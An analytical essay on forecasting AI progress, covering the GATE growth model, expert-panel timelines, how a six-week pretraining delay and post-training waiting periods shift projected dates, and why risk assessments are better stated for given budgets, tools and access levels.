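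Economic growth models also project what AI produces. In Epoch AI's model, GATE, investment pays for computing, which trains and runs more capable AI. The AI automates tasks, and the resulting growth can pay for more computing. Epoch AI calls this central process an automation feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that GATE divides AI research and development into many tasks and assumes a gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20 percent of them and the amount needed to automate all of them. If that gap is small, AI goes quickly from helping researchers to replacing them.

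*GATE* (2025) also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to build computing capacity and other equipment very quickly. These costs account for some of the bottlenecks that Jones, Kording and Marinescu worry about, but they don't account for whether a hospital will let AI prescribe drugs. GATE still links capability to output largely through the tasks that AI can do, so a forecaster who expects licensing or distrust to hold AI back should lower GATE's estimates or model those obstacles separately.

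### Why expert panels give later dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform top professionals at non-physical work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume the milestone comes before 2100, which both groups thought about 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median would fall in the late 2050s.

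The panel's definition is very demanding. The AI has to:

- outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation
- do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each one
- be commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of human labour
- convince more than half of the panel that all this has happened

The word "every" makes a big difference, because the date depends on the slowest occupation. Suppose there are 200 occupations, and AI has a 99 percent chance of having passed each one by a given year. If those chances were independent, AI would have only a 13 percent chance of having passed them all. Progress in one occupation usually comes with progress in others, so the actual effect is smaller.

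The panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks on METR's benchmark 80 percent of the time, which helps separate the effect of the definition from disagreement about the trend. At the time, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. If the 80 percent horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in January 2027.

| Milestone | 3.6-month trend | Superforecasters | Experts |
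|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | January 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Not measured | 2047 | 2050 |

The trend and the panel's distant dates refer to different milestones, which accounts for two decades of the gap between them. Only about one to three years comes from doubting the trend.

But definitions don't explain why the panel expects the rest of the work to take two decades. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, possibly including AI that can do all digital tasks, a milestone similar to the panel's. They probably disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development and how well progress in programming will carry over to other work.

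The panel has already underestimated the pace of progress on one comparable question. Its experts expected the 80 percent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a weak reason to bring forward the panel's later dates, since they depend on much more than software.

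The panel also expects AI to have a large influence before it reaches the milestone. On average, experts gave a 70 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, but their answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AI that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation by 2039. Predicting when AI will reach a capability is therefore a poor substitute for forecasting its effects, even when the same people do both.

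### What a six-week delay in training changes

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a huge amount of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A postponement of 2.5 days is what one would get if about 6 percent of progress in those six weeks depended on the run starting on time.

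The estimate is so low largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can still improve existing models through post-training, use them to write code and run experiments, and look for better training methods. They also had three recent unreleased models to work with, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. When pretraining starts in January, researchers can apply what they have learned in the meantime, so they may recover part of the lost time.

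The most important assumption is that the next advances don't need a better pretrained model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training today's pretrained models would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are wrong, and progress soon stalls without a new pretrained model, the postponement could be much closer to six weeks.

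Amodei nevertheless called the delay very substantial, reasoning that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks may erase a good part of one company's lead while barely changing when anyone first builds a dangerous system.

Limits on how companies use a finished model have a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and Amodei suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these estimates:

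| Restriction | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waits apply to every new model, so their effects add up, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months. The delay isn't longer because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

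All these numbers come from one family of models with very uncertain inputs. But the comparison shows why forecasters need to estimate who can use the next AI model, for what, and what they can do without it, as well as when it will be trained.

### One model with three budgets and two levels of access

A forecaster can make these conditions explicit by giving a separate estimate for each. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society under several hypothetical scenarios. People who disagree about whether a scenario will happen can still compare what they would expect if it did.

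Suppose a software company uses an AI model to repair faults in its products. The numbers here are invented. With restricted access, the model can only suggest repairs, which engineers must test and install. With broad access, it can test and install them itself, which allows up to ten times as many repairs. The company spends $200, $2,000 or $20,000 a day running the model.

Such differences in budget are realistic. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

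Let B be the budget as a multiple of $200, and let X be 1 for restricted access and 10 for broad access. If the smallest budget and restricted access give ten repairs a day, and both inputs have equal weight, the production function becomes

repairs per day = 10 · (½·B^ρ + ½·X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily a larger budget can make up for less access. When the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to 10·√(B·X). For example, a budget of $2,000 with restricted access gives 10·√10, or about 32 repairs.

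| Daily budget | Access | Repairs at elasticity 0.5 | Repairs at elasticity 1 | Repairs at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Restricted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $2,000 | Restricted | 18 | 32 | 43 |
| $20,000 | Restricted | 20 | 100 | 303 |
| $200 | Broad | 18 | 32 | 43 |
| $2,000 | Broad | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $20,000 | Broad | 182 | 316 | 433 |

A forecaster who chooses one elasticity gets six conditional estimates. At an elasticity of 1, they range from 10 to 316 repairs, even though the model is the same in all six. A forecast that considers only the model therefore leaves out most of what determines the number of repairs.

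The elasticity also changes which decision matters most. A low elasticity makes broad access more valuable only if access is the scarce input. With $20,000 a day, broad access multiplies repairs by about nine at elasticity 0.5, because the model has plenty of computing but engineers can't install its repairs fast enough. At elasticity 2, it multiplies them by only 1.43. With $200 a day, broad access multiplies repairs by 1.8 at the lower elasticity and 4.3 at the higher one.

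People who need a single number can average the estimates, weighting each by how likely its conditions are. Suppose the company will spend $2,000 a day and has a 20 percent chance of granting broad access. At elasticity 1, the average is 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 100, or about 45 repairs. Publishing only the average would hide that one management decision could triple the result, from 32 repairs to 100.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for most kinds of work, and estimates for AI research from the same company data were either 2.58 or roughly zero. The company could estimate it by running the model at two budgets with both levels of access. These four results would in principle be enough to fit the base rate, the weights, the elasticity and the true size of the difference in access. The two remaining combinations would test the formula. If its predictions were far off, the company should rely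 on the measured results and stop extrapolating.

### Consequences for risk assessment

The same table could show how many weaknesses an attacker exploits instead of how many faults a company repairs. In that case, a low estimate is reassuring only under the conditions that produced it. An assessment should therefore state what tools, accounts and starting access it assumes the model has, whether the model can act without approval, and who is trying to stop it. For example, AISI's Zero Energy result applies only to a model that starts with inside access and faces no security team.

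Testers should also try several budgets and report how the results change. For example, a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would not have shown that some models could complete AISI's older company network. The largest budget should be well above current use. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use rose 62 percent between September and October 2026. At that rate, it would increase tenfold in under five months, and an assessment based on current use would soon be out of date.

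A rise in spending or a new permission can matter as much as a new model, but proposed rules often focus on the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would begin with risk assessments. In the passage Lifland quotes, companies would carry them out each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. That schedule would cover a new model with the same permissions as its predecessor, but it could miss an existing model that gains access to a company's payment system.

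Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but point out that developers could still improve a model after pretraining. They could also give it more inference compute or better tools without changing its perplexity.

A better rule would also require a new assessment when a developer gives a model important new tools, lets it act without human approval, removes safeguards or greatly raises its budget. The developer could reuse results from any earlier assessment that covered the new conditions, which is another reason to test more combinations of conditions than anyone currently plans to allow. Amodei's proposal would also put independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees, and they would be in a good position to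 notice when a model's permissions change.
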